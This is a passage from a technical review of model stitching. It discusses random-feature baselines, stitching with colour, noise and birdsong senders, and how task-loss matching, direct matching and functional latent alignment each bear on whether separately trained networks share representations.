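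Adding random units to a layer gives the readout more features to combine while keeping the old ones. It also brings the layer's inner products closer to those of its kernel, and with a well-chosen weight penalty it rarely reduces accuracy. Once the layer closely matches the kernel, more units stop helping, because the remaining error comes from the kernel itself. This limit, in addition to overfitting, may be part of why the MNIST curve flattens.

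A random layer added on top replaces the previous activations with a function of them. The new activations therefore cannot contain any information about the input that the previous ones lacked, and they may contain less. The same is true of trained layers, but training selects what to discard. A network trained to recognise digits can discard the thickness of the pen stroke. A random layer does not distinguish the stroke's thickness from its shape, so it degrades the information about both.

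Even in very wide layers, where little information is lost outright, the angles between inputs shrink with depth, as the ReLU kernel showed. One random ReLU layer without offsets reduces a small angle θ (in radians) by about θ²/3π, so large angles shrink much faster than small ones. After 20 random layers, two inputs that started 90° apart are about 19° apart, and two that started 30° apart are about 14° apart, so similar pairs are harder to tell from dissimilar ones. Large readout weights would compensate, but training by small steps is slow to find them, and a penalty on large weights works against them. Layers of finite width also distort distances at random, and these distortions build up with depth.

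The number of features available to a readout often shrinks with depth as well. Before the second block of ResNet-18, an MNIST image is represented by 64 grids of 7 by 7 positions, or 3,136 numbers. The final classifier receives only 512. Depth and narrowness therefore both reduce the accuracy of the readout at the end of the network, and the experiment by Smith and colleagues cannot separate their effects. An experimenter could separate them by adding random units to the last layer until it had 3,136 outputs and measuring how much of the lost accuracy came back.

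One network reached 82.9% accuracy after 17 random convolutional layers, probably in part because of its residual connections. Huang's 2015 warning that useful information "may not pass through two or more purely random hidden layers" is therefore too pessimistic if taken literally, but it describes the trend correctly.

### Sentences and algorithmic tasks

The best-known test of random features in language is *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019). It turned sentences into vectors using encoders with random weights, trained only a classifier on top, and compared the results with those of well-known trained sentence encoders. The trained encoders gained surprisingly little over the random ones on a standard set of classification tasks. However, the random encoders started from pretrained word vectors, in which words of similar meaning already lie close together, and only the way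 of combining the words was random. Much of what a sentiment classifier needs is in the words themselves, so the result reflects the tasks and the word vectors more than the random networks.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left the middle layers of small transformers random and trained only the input embeddings and the output layer. The networks learned to do modular addition, recall associations and check whether parentheses balance. This doesn't test a linear readout alone, because training can also adapt the embeddings to the random layers. The setup is closer to stitching than an extreme learning machine is, since a stitching connector also learns what to feed into frozen layers. The results suggest that a trained map can make use of the frozen layers after it even if those layers were never trained.

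### From digits to photographs

Random features fall further behind trained networks on photographs. CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs that Bansal and colleagues used, has ten categories like MNIST, but a linear classifier on its raw pixels gets only about 40% right. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) included a random-features classifier in its CIFAR-10 evaluation. With 256,000 features and some added training images, it reached about 86%, against about 98% for the best trained network evaluated. Its convolutional filters were small patches from the training images, so its features reflected what photographs look like but not which categories they belong to. It also needed five times as many features as there were original training images, far more than any layer has in the networks that people usually stitch.

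Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories is right 0.1% of the time. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2017), in *Split-Brain Autoencoders*, trained linear readouts on each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, shrinking each layer's spatial grid so that every readout had roughly 9,000 inputs. With random weights, the accuracies were 11.6%, 17.1%, 16.9%, 16.3% and 14.1%. With weights trained on ImageNet, they were 19.3%, 36.3%, 44.2%, 48.3% and 50.5%. The random network's accuracy peaks at the second layer and then declines, as the untrained ResNet-18's does on digits, while the trained network's accuracy rises at every layer. AlexNet is an old network, and current classifiers get about 90% of ImageNet right, so the gap between random features and the best trained networks is now much larger.

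We can compare the tasks by how much of the accuracy gap between guessing and a trained network the random features close. On MNIST, the best layer of the untrained ResNet-18 closes 99% of the gap to the trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the random-features classifier, which uses patches from real photographs, closes about 86% of the gap to the best trained network of its time. On ImageNet, the untrained AlexNet closes 34%, even though the comparison is with a linear readout of the trained version of the same small network.

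The strength of a successful stitch as evidence also depends on the task. Two digit classifiers may stitch well simply because digits are easy to decode from almost any wide layer, trained or not. Random features cannot explain a low stitching penalty between two ImageNet classifiers, because a connector could decode very little from an untrained AlexNet. For ImageNet, the decodability explanation has to rely on features learned in training.

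## Stitching experiments with senders that share nothing with the receiver

Experimenters can test more directly what a successful stitch shows by joining networks they have trained to rely on different information, or by using no sender at all. In the workshop paper *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Smith and Marcu (2024) argued that two networks can make the same predictions while representing very different information. Smith and colleagues published the full set of experiments in 2025.

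They mostly followed Bansal and colleagues' procedure, including the 1×1 connector, and cut two networks with the same architecture at the same layer. They called a pair compatible at a layer if the stitching penalty was zero or negative. The smaller experiments below use ResNet-18 unless stated otherwise.

### Four versions of the coloured digits

The images are MNIST digits in white on a background of one of ten colours. The shade varies randomly by about 10% between images, so a network cannot simply memorise ten exact colour values. There are four versions of the data:

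- Correlated: every digit has its own colour (each 0 is on red, each 1 on green), so either shape or colour gives the answer.
- Digit: the colours are random and the label is the digit, so a network has to use shape.
- Colour: the colours are random and the label is the colour, so shape is present but useless.
- Colour-Only: the images are plain patches with no digit, and the label is the colour.

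A network trained on Correlated images could rely on shape, colour or a mixture, and its accuracy on more Correlated images would not show which. Training on the other versions produces networks whose cue is known. Because only the data changes and the network design stays the same, the points where the networks are cut also match. In a summary for general readers, Smith and colleagues explain that the difference matters because some of the rules networks learn are more likely than others to hold in real-world use.

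Smith and colleagues trained and tested the connectors on Correlated images, as an experimenter with no other data would. The table gives the test accuracies, averaged over five random initialisations, for a cut before the first residual block.

| Network | Uncut | As sender into the Digit network | As receiver from the Digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
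| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The Digit network scores 97.8% on its own. Replacing its first layers with those of the Colour network, which had learned to classify by background, raises the score to 99.9%, and the stitched networks beat the Digit network at every cut. The usual interpretation would be that the two networks represent the same information.

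The table also undermines the idea that stitching can rank representations. If a sender that improves the receiver has the better representation, then Colour-Only and Digit are each better than the other. Colour-Only raises the Digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and Digit raises the Colour-Only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. Even stitching the Digit network to itself raises its accuracy to about 99.5%. A connector that only passed the activations on would have left the accuracy at 97.8%, so this one must have learned something from the Correlated images, probably how colour relates to the label.

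Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching in both directions, but that would not have helped here. Stitching works both from Colour into Digit and from Digit into Colour, because the two cues give exactly the same information about the label on Correlated images.

One objection to this first experiment is that the connector may have extracted digit shapes from the Colour network's features and passed them to the receiver, which needs them. The Colour network's training images contained digits, and nothing in its training rewarded it for discarding their shapes. Before the first residual block, an image has passed through only one convolution and a pooling step, so much of the shape information probably survives.

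### Removing the digits, then the sender

To rule out such a leak, Smith and colleagues took a network trained on Colour-Only patches as the sender and a network trained on ordinary greyscale digits as the receiver. They trained and tested the connector only on the plain patches, which contain no shapes. The receiver's ten outputs, which had stood for digits, now had to stand for colours. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every cut, compared with the receiver's own 99.0% on digits.

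Those two percentages come from different tests, and recognising a plain colour is much easier than recognising a handwritten digit. The digit network also reached 100% on the patches at every cut when it was its own sender, so the sender did not need to be trained on colours. A linear readout of an untrained ResNet-18 also classifies these patches perfectly. The experiment is still a clear counterexample to the premise behind the shared-code reading, because the last layers of a digit recogniser perfectly classified activations that contained no information about digits.

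The next control dispenses with the sender:

1. For each of the ten categories, draw a random centre, a vector with as many entries as the receiver normally gets at the cut. Each entry is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Make 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per category by copying the centre and adding independent, normally distributed noise to every entry. The standard deviation of the noise, which Smith and colleagues call the radius, is 0.1.
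3. Clamp every entry to the range 0 to 1.
4. Train the connector for four passes through these examples so that the receiver gives the right category.

Before the second residual block, each example has 64 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, or 3,136 entries. Neighbouring positions are unrelated, and none of the entries were computed from an image. The stitches into the Digit network were again fully compatible.

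Smith and colleagues also estimated the rank of the activations after the receiver's first layer, which is the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. Noise gave a different rank from the activations of trained senders, and the Digit and Correlated senders also differed clearly from each other for cuts before the second and third residual blocks. These differences show that the receiver processes the inputs differently even though it gives the same answers, though equal ranks would not have shown that two senders are alike.

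The results were less uniform in VGG19, which has no residual connections. Noise stitched well into VGG19 networks trained on Digit or Correlated images, but inconsistently into those trained on Colour or Colour-Only. In the worst case, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the connector's random initialization. Smith and colleagues suggest that residual connections may make stitching easier, or that VGG19's larger grids (32 by 32 at that cut) may be harder for a position-wise connector.

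### Shifted labels and smaller weights

Smith and colleagues also ran the shifted-label test, in which a network is stitched to itself and must classify a 7 as an 8, on networks trained on the coloured data. The greyscale digit network lost accuracy at early cuts, but the Colour-Only network was sometimes perfect even when cut before the first residual block. Shifts of two and three places gave similar results, as did every non-zero shift for one digit network. Smith and colleagues suspect that the early losses arise because the digits are unevenly clustered at those cuts. The position-wise connector probably contributes, since it cannot move strokes to different positions, as turning a 7 into an 8 would require.

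Smith and colleagues tried to prevent such relabelling by restricting the connector further, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights. At the mildest setting, a network trained to name background colours still stitched into a network trained to name digits with at least 99.9% accuracy at every cut. A penalty ten times stronger caused failures, even when a network was stitched into itself. At the cut before Block 5, which is the output of the last residual block, the colour network scored 66% when stitched into the digit network and only 23% when stitched into itself. These are single, rather erratic figures, but they provide no evidence that a penalty on weights separates similar networks from dissimilar ones.

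### ImageNet, birdsong and noise

Recognising digits and colours is easy, so Smith and colleagues repeated the experiments with ResNet-50 networks trained on harder tasks. One receiver was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer predicts the category, so a network must rely more on shape. Another was trained to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms (images of sound) and classified 78.0% of the recordings correctly.

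They trained and tested each connector on the sender's kind of data. For the birdsong receiver, this was photographs from the first ten ImageNet categories (seven fish and three birds). The table shows how often the stitched network's top answer was correct. The target is the receiver's accuracy on its own data, except for the Stylized network, whose target is its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is higher than its accuracy on its own data.

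| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final linear layer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Ten ImageNet categories → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

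The birdsong network's final layer thus classifies photographs of fish and birds more accurately than the whole network classifies birdsong (78.0%), though these are different tasks. Before stitching, the network scored 6.6% on the photographs, no better than guessing. The rise in accuracy along the row is more informative. Accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing when the birdsong layers have to process photographic features, and high when they only have to apply a linear classifier.

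Stitching the ImageNet sender into the Stylized network gives the same rise in accuracy, from about the receiver's level on these photographs to nearly the sender's 76.1%. The decodability explanation predicts this rise.

In the noise experiments, the categories are a thousand random centres, so guessing is right 0.1% of the time. The stitches reached 100% accuracy from the fourth block on, and also at some later cuts of a second, better-trained ImageNet network. Stitching was even easier with ten, five or two centres, and with two it reached 100% after a single pass through the data.

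Smith and colleagues also joined autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image to a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. They used a connector to join an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits, with 128 numbers in between. In one version, they paired each kind of clothing with a digit and trained the connector to reproduce a randomly chosen image of that digit. In the other, they matched the connector's outputs one-to-one with the vectors of real digit images, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance, and trained the connector to reduce that total distance.

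Both versions turned clothes into shapes that looked like digits, and an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave the same result. The evidence is only visual. A decoder trained only on digits will probably draw something digit-like from any vector close to those it received in training, so the pictures show that a linear map can move clothing vectors near those training vectors.

### Why some stitches failed

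Stitching the Stylized ImageNet network into the ImageNet network reached 49.2% accuracy at best, far below its target. Smith and colleagues offer two possible reasons for such failures. Training may have missed a mapping that exists, since they trained every connector in the table for 20 passes with the same learning rate and no tuning. Alternatively, the sender may not separate the categories well enough. They favour the second reason here because the Stylized ImageNet network classifies only 56.2% of its own images correctly.

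The algebra for the last cut supports both. A connector there can almost certainly reproduce the scores of any linear readout of the sender, including the sender's own final classifier, so training missed a connector at least 7 points better than the one it found. The remaining gap of about 20 points is too large to blame on training alone and reflects how hard the stylised pictures are for this sender. Every cut in that row would count as a success against the ImageNet network's 7.2% on stylised pictures, so whether stitching succeeded depends on the choice of target.

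The failures at the first two blocks with noise need another explanation, because the sender's clusters could hardly be better separated.

### Are well-clustered categories enough?

Smith and colleagues widened the noise clusters to test their view that good clustering explains the successful stitches. With a cut before the third block of ResNet-18, they raised the cluster radius from 0.5 to 1.0 and kept the centres fixed. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% for a receiver trained on digits and from 99.8% to 96.6% for one trained on colour patches. They attribute the fall to lower separability, but note elsewhere that they had not verified how separable the clusters are, which can be calculated from the way the clusters were generated.

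At that cut, the receiver takes 128 channels on a 4-by-4 grid, or 2,048 numbers. Two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so two centres are typically √(2,048/6) ≈ 18.5 apart. Before the second block, where the receiver takes 3,136 numbers, the distance would be about 23.

At radius 1.0, before clamping, an example is typically √2,048 ≈ 45 away from its centre, which is further than the centres are from each other. A linear classifier can still separate two categories because it needs only the position along the line joining their centres, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 1. The halfway point is 9.2 standard deviations from either centre, so an example crosses it with a probability of about 10^−20.

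Clamping changes the numbers considerably but not the conclusion. At radius 1.0, it sets about 63% of all entries to exactly 0 or 1. This reduces the distance between the category averages from 18.5 to about 6.9, and the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.42 per entry, so the averages are still about 16 standard deviations apart. The 6,000 training examples per category are enough to estimate the averages precisely. A linear readout of the full vector should therefore make almost no errors at any radius in the experiment, so the fall to 96.0% must have another cause.

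The position-wise connector is a plausible one. If the receiver responds in the same way at all 16 grid positions, the stitched network can use only the activations averaged over the grid. The centres have no pattern that repeats from one position to the next, so averaging shrinks both the differences between them and the noise by a factor of four. Combining the 16 positions therefore no longer strengthens the evidence, and 16 noise widths become about 4. The table compares the measurements with this limiting case, calculated with clamping and with the ten centres treated as equally far apart.

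| Radius | Gap in noise widths, full vector | Gap in noise widths, averaged over the grid | Best accuracy from the averages | Measured, digit receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 8.8 | nearly 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 4.6 | about 94% | 97.3% |
| 1.0 | 16 | 4.1 | about 89% | 96.0% |

The measured accuracy starts to fall at about the radius where the averages start to overlap, and it stays between the best accuracy from the averages and the near-perfect accuracy available from the full vector. This is expected if the receiver partly distinguishes grid positions, as convolutional layers do near the edges of a small grid. Short training may also contribute. At radius 0.5 even the averages allow almost perfect accuracy, so the connector or the frozen layers lost the missing 0.3 points in some other way. Training a linear readout on the same clamped vectors, and training the connector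 for longer, would show how much each cause matters.

The categories stay linearly separable throughout the radius experiment, so it measures how much of the sender's separability a position-wise connector and a frozen receiver can use.

The ImageNet row for noise shows that tight clusters are not always sufficient either. At radius 0.1 and the first cut, where ResNet-50 has 64 channels, the centres are about 33 noise widths apart in the grid averages alone, yet accuracy was 4.8%. Too few channels may be one obstacle, because the connector construction around a tie needs 999 independent directions for a thousand categories, and the layers at the successive cuts have 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. But the stitch with 512 channels reached 96.6%, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The earlier cuts also leave more frozen layers for the training signal to pass through, and Smith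 and colleagues suggest that slightly longer training might have made them work. The results better support a narrower version of their explanation, that clustered categories are enough when the connector can deliver the clusters to layers that keep them apart.

### What the results imply for ordinary networks

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that successful networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across different tasks and kinds of data, and cited stitching as evidence. Smith and colleagues "strongly disagree" that such convergence could explain their results, because it is hard to see what model of reality photographs, birdsong and random noise could share. They accept that networks may converge, but argue that the evidence has to come from something other than functional alignment.

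A stitch that works with noise proves that stitching can succeed without shared information, but two networks trained on the same photographs may still share some. Smith and colleagues chose pairs that they knew to be different, so their experiments cannot measure how different an ordinary pair is.

Athanasiadis and colleagues trained one sender on CIFAR-10 photographs with added pixels whose colour gave away the category. This sender did barely better than guessing on the unmodified photographs. When they stitched it into an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using the modified photographs, the hybrid's answers still agreed closely with the ordinary network's at late cuts.

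They also showed that a connector can learn to use a feature that neither network was trained on. The sender was trained on ImageNet photographs and the receiver on ordinary CIFAR-10, so neither had seen the telltale pixels. A connector trained on images containing those pixels still came to depend on them. This happened with direct matching, which uses no labels, as well as with task-loss matching.

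Their remedy uses the information that the sender discards. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations nearly match those for the real image. The receiver's original network may still respond quite differently to the two images. They then train the connector on the synthetic images to reproduce the receiver's own responses, and test it on ordinary images. If the two networks discard different information, those responses are misleading targets and the stitch fails. Training on labels alone does not have this effect, because the labels do not depend on the receiver's responses.

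Under this test, agreement with the receiver was highest when the receiver was stitched to itself, lower for a network trained from a different random start, and lower again for one trained largely without labels. For the sender that relied on the telltale pixels, agreement fell quickly to chance. Ordinary pairs thus seem to share something that the contrived pair lacks, although even two ordinary networks looked less alike than they do under standard stitching. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check the ranking against, so they judged the test by whether its results matched reasonable expectations.

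## What trained connectors do between networks trained on the same task

Athanasiadis and colleagues found signs that two ordinary networks share something, but a stitched network's accuracy cannot show whether its connector translates one network's activations into the other's or only passes on the category. The connector's output is better evidence, because a translation should resemble the receiver's usual activations for the same image, whereas a connector that only passes on the category can produce any activations that the receiver classifies correctly.

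### Two ways to fit a connector

Let *Q(x)* be the activations that the receiver normally gets from the first layers of its own network, so that *R(Q(x))* is the output of the original, uncut network. Task-loss matching solves

min over *W, b* of the average over *(x, y)* of loss[ *R(W·S(x) + b)*, *y* ]

where *y* is the label and the loss is usually cross-entropy. Direct matching solves

min over *W, b* of the average over *x* of ‖*W·S(x) + b − Q(x)*‖²

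The labels do not appear in the second formula, and neither do the receiver's frozen layers *R*.

Direct matching has an exact solution. Csiszárik and colleagues put the sender's activations in a table *A*, with an extra column of ones for the offset, and the receiver's usual activations in a table *B*. Both tables have one row for each grid position in each image. The best connector is *A⁺B*. An extreme learning machine computes its readout the same way, but its targets are the labels instead of the receiver's activations.

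### Layers that match other layers as well as themselves

Balogh and Jelasity compared the two methods in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten ViT-Ti networks (small vision transformers) on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights, with average accuracies of 93.6% and 88.9% respectively. They stitched every network to itself at every pair of layers. For example, if the sender ends after block 7 and the receiver starts after block 2, the image goes through blocks 3 to 7 twice. They scored each pair by its relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the original network's.

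Any reasonable measure of similarity should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Task-loss matching did so for only 51 of the 80 ResNet-18 layers (63.75%) and 29 of the 120 ViT-Ti layers (24.17%), even though every connector started from the direct matching solution. That solution was computed from 100 images, and the connector was then trained on the task loss for 30 passes. In a harder test, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether a layer's best match in a different network was at the same depth.

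| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by stitched accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by closeness of fit | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
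| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

Direct matching scores perfectly within a network simply because the least-squares fit of a layer to itself is the identity map. Between different networks, where this trivial solution isn't available, direct matching still does much better than task-loss matching for ResNet-18. For ViT-Ti, both methods have stitched accuracy close to chance.

The test also counts a narrow miss the same as a wide one. In the ResNet-18 results, a sender that ends after the last block has a relative accuracy of 1.00 (to two decimals) with every receiver, so its best match depends on fractions of a percentage point. The low identification rates therefore mainly reflect how little the task-loss score changes from one layer to another, which is still a serious fault in a measure of similarity.

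### Activations the receiver does not normally get

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss training produces connectors whose outputs are unlike the receiver's usual activations. They tested this with a detector for each layer:

1. Train a separate, full-size classifier to predict the category from the receiver's usual activations at that layer.
2. For any activations, compute an energy from the classifier's ten scores *sₖ*, namely −log Σ exp(*sₖ*). The energy is low when at least one category gets a high score.
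3. Train the classifier further so that the energy is low for activations from CIFAR-10-like images and high for activations from a collection of 300,000 unrelated images.
4. Compare the energies of the connector's outputs with those of the receiver's usual activations.

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen connector output has a higher energy than a randomly chosen usual activation. A score of 0.5 means the detector does not separate the two sets at all, and a score of 1 means it separates them completely. The detectors were not trained on connector outputs, so they may miss some of the ways those outputs are unusual, but this also makes scores near 1 more convincing.

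The table shows some of the ResNet-18 results. Each cell contains the relative accuracy, followed by the detector's score.

| Sender ends after | Receiver starts after block 1 | After block 3 | After block 5 | After block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.98 |
| Block 3 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.96 |
| Block 5 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
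| Block 8 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.70 |

The result in the bottom-left cell is the hardest to explain as translation. The activations after block 8 have one-eighth the spatial resolution in each direction of those after block 1, and they mostly reflect the category. A connector cannot rebuild the local detail that block 2 normally receives. Yet the stitched network is as accurate as the original, and the detector completely separates the connector's outputs from normal activations. The connector must be passing on the category in a form that seven further blocks preserve.

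The last column also provides a check on the linear construction, because a stitch after block 8 is a linear readout of the sender. Receivers that start earlier should do at least as well wherever a suitable tie exists. Across all 64 pairs, relative accuracy is never more than 0.01 below its value for the same sender in the last column. This is mildly surprising, because the construction does not guarantee it for position-wise connectors.

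The detector's score was 0.90 or higher for 37 of the 64 pairs. Some of these are failed stitches from early senders into late receivers, where unusual activations are expected. The score was also high in some cases where the connector initially reproduced the receiver's activations exactly. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched block 6 to itself, the connector started as the identity map, but the score was 0.89 after task-loss training. Training thus moved the connector away from the receiver's normal activations, even though leaving it unchanged would have preserved accuracy.

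Early layers are an exception. When the sender and receiver were cut at the same early block, the detector classified the outputs as normal, both within a network and between networks. An ordinary connector may really be translating at these layers. But each connector started from the direct matching solution, and one trained from random weights might have reached a different solution.

Two further controls in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* make it unlikely that resizing one grid to fit another caused the results. Task-loss matching also produced unfamiliar activations in a ResNet whose grids were all the same size, and in the vision transformers, which need no resizing. In a ViT-Ti trained on ImageNet, distant layers stitched well after only five epochs of training.

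In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues had tried a simpler test of the idea that connectors exploit the receiver, which they called the "hacking" hypothesis. They measured the mean squared distance between the connector's outputs and the receiver's usual activations. The distance was typically larger for task-trained connectors than for connectors trained to reproduce those activations, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, and they considered the test inconclusive. Squared distance counts every direction equally, so it can miss a small but unusual change that affects the receiver. A detector trained on the receiver's activations can pick up such a change.

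### Better accuracy with a worse fit

Csiszárik and colleagues tracked connectors during training in Tiny-10, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the fit with *R²*, the share of the variation in the receiver's usual activations that a connector reproduces. When training started from the direct matching solution, cross-entropy improved, but *R²* fell, as did the CKA between the connector's outputs and the usual activations.

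As they point out, *R²* had to fall because the connector started from the best possible fit. The experiment also shows that the connector with the closest fit is not the most accurate one, because direct matching ignores where the receiver's decision boundaries are.

In another experiment, they stitched a ResNet-20, a small residual network, to itself. The connector started as the identity map, and the training loss included a penalty on the CKA between the connector's outputs and the receiver's usual activations. After two passes through the data, CKA had dropped below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. When they stitched different ResNets together, CKA averaged 0.92. A receiver can therefore stay about as accurate on activations that are less like its own than those translated from another network. Because the penalty pushed CKA down, this does not show that ordinary training would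 lower it as much.

Separate training runs can find different connectors, which one might not expect if a connector were translating between two fixed codes. Csiszárik and colleagues trained connectors from different random starts, kept those with at least 80% relative accuracy, and tested weighted averages of pairs. At most layers of Tiny-10, the averages worked about as well as the originals. At the first three layers they often did not, so these layers have more than one working connector, even though direct matching gives a single best fit there.

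### Connectors of low rank

A connector that passes on only which of ten categories an input belongs to needs at most nine independent directions, far fewer than most layers have. Csiszárik and colleagues limited connectors to rank 4, 8 and 16. For task-loss matching, they wrote *W* as the product of a tall matrix and a wide one, with the chosen rank as the inner dimension, and trained both. For direct matching, they took the full least-squares solution and kept only the directions in which its outputs varied most, which gives the best possible fit for that rank.

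At equal rank, task-loss matching gave clearly higher accuracy than direct matching, and the reported results were similar across the layers of Tiny-10 and in ResNet-20. The directions with the most variation are therefore not always those that matter for the receiver's answer. The two methods also differed when the connectors were sparse. With 80 to 90% of the weights set to zero, the accuracy of direct matching collapsed, while task-loss matching still found a useful connector.

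We would expect these results if the connector builds a new classifier, but they do not prove that it does. The two networks could instead share a large code, of which the receiver's later layers use only a small part. Task-loss matching would then find that part first. The rank limit is also looser than it sounds, because it applies separately at each grid position. On a 32-by-32 grid, a rank-4 connector still passes on 4,096 numbers per image. In the first two layers of Tiny-10, which have 16 channels, rank 16 is no restriction.

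The strictest version of the test would cut the networks just before the final classifier, where averaging removes the spatial grid, and compare a rank-9 connector with a full-rank one. The rank of a connector trained without a rank limit would be weaker evidence, because it usually starts from a least-squares solution with many directions, and training is unlikely to remove the ones that do no harm.

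### Direct matching often works without labels

The strongest evidence for a shared code is that direct matching can work without using labels. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it performed "fairly well in many cases", including almost every layer of Tiny-10 and roughly the first half of the residual blocks in ResNet-20. Accuracy collapsed at several other layers.

In their appendix, Csiszárik and colleagues give exact figures for Inception V1, a larger convolutional network, trained to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of celebrities. Between two such networks, direct matching kept 98.73% to 99.98% of the receiver's accuracy, depending on the layer, and task-loss matching kept 99.84% to 100.08%. But they warn that always giving the more common answer to each question yields 87.63% of the receiver's accuracy. The table therefore shows how much of the gap between this baseline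 and the receiver's accuracy each method closes. It also includes a sender trained on ImageNet instead of faces.

| Layer | Direct matching, face sender | Task-loss matching, face sender | Direct matching, ImageNet sender | Task-loss matching, ImageNet sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 96% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| 3b | 90% | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| 4d | 90% | 99% | 47% | 87% |
| 5b | 99% | 101% | 64% | 76% |

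For two networks trained on the same task, a connector trained without labels closes at least 90% of the gap. Decodability alone does not predict this, because it only requires the category to be available in the sender and does not constrain the rest of the receiver's activations. The ImageNet sender does worse with direct matching, especially in the middle layers, as one would expect if the networks share general visual features but not more specialised ones.

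At late layers, however, direct matching still depends indirectly on the labels. The receiver was trained on labels, and its late activations cluster by the category it will predict, so a connector fitted to those activations is also fitted to the receiver's predictions. If the sender's activations also form one tight cluster per category, a linear map can send each cluster to the matching cluster in the receiver, whatever cues the sender relied on.

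Athanasiadis and colleagues' results fit this account. Their sender that relied on telltale pixels agreed closely with an ordinary network at deep layers under both direct matching and task-loss matching. In a small vision transformer, direct matching scored low for this sender at most cuts, but the agreement returned at the last one. Success at a late layer is therefore weak evidence for a shared code.

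Direct matching can also fail where one would expect it to succeed. In *Model Stitching*, connectors trained for 30 passes to reproduce the receiver's activations did not reach high accuracy, although task-trained connectors got close to 90% in four passes. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that only a few directions matter for the task, and that a connector cannot be trained to prioritize them without task information.

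A linear map can closely predict a network's activations and still fail when its predictions replace them. In a small experiment with language models, Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to the rescaled activations of the larger Pythia-410M. The map had an *R²* of 0.88 and an average cosine similarity of 0.97. When they replaced the larger model's activations at one layer with the mapped ones, the share of its answers that contained the correct phrase fell from 8.8% to 0.25%, or to 0.76% when they corrected the length of the vectors. Putting the larger model's own activations through the same replacement procedure had no effect.

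The experiment shows that activations can have a high average similarity and still lack information the receiver needs. A cosine of 0.97 may come largely from a component that all the activations share and that contains no information about the question. The experiment cannot show that the two models lack a shared code, because it covers only one pair of models and one layer, and the model gave few correct answers to begin with.

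Balogh and Jelasity still recommend direct matching, partly because its scores track differences in the accuracy of linear readouts. When they compared CIFAR-10 ResNet layers with low-rank approximations of those layers, the rank correlation with those differences was 0.92 for direct matching and 0.72 for CKA. This supports direct matching as a general-purpose measure, but it cannot help decide between a shared code and linear decodability, because the test itself judges measures by linear decodability.

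### Matching the receiver's later responses

Task-loss matching accepts any activations that lead to the right answer, while direct matching penalises every difference, including those that the receiver's later layers ignore. Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed an objective between the two in 2025, which they call functional latent alignment. It minimises the average over images of

Σ *Cₗ*·‖*a′ₗ − aₗ*‖ / ‖*aₗ*‖

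where the sum runs over the layers from the cut to the last one before the final classifier. Here *aₗ* stands for the activations that the receiver's original network normally has at layer *l*, *a′ₗ* for those it has when its input comes from the connector, and *Cₗ* for weights that add up to 1. With all the weight on the cut itself, this is direct matching with rescaled distances. With equal weights, the default, the connector also has to reproduce how the receiver processes its input.

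The new objective alone was not enough, because it also gave high agreement at deep layers for the sender that relied on telltale pixels. Training on synthetic images that the sender cannot distinguish from real ones had a larger effect. With these images, agreement for that sender fell to chance whether the connector was trained with direct matching, functional latent alignment or the receiver's own output probabilities. Connectors trained on these images also largely stopped using telltale pixels that were new to both networks.

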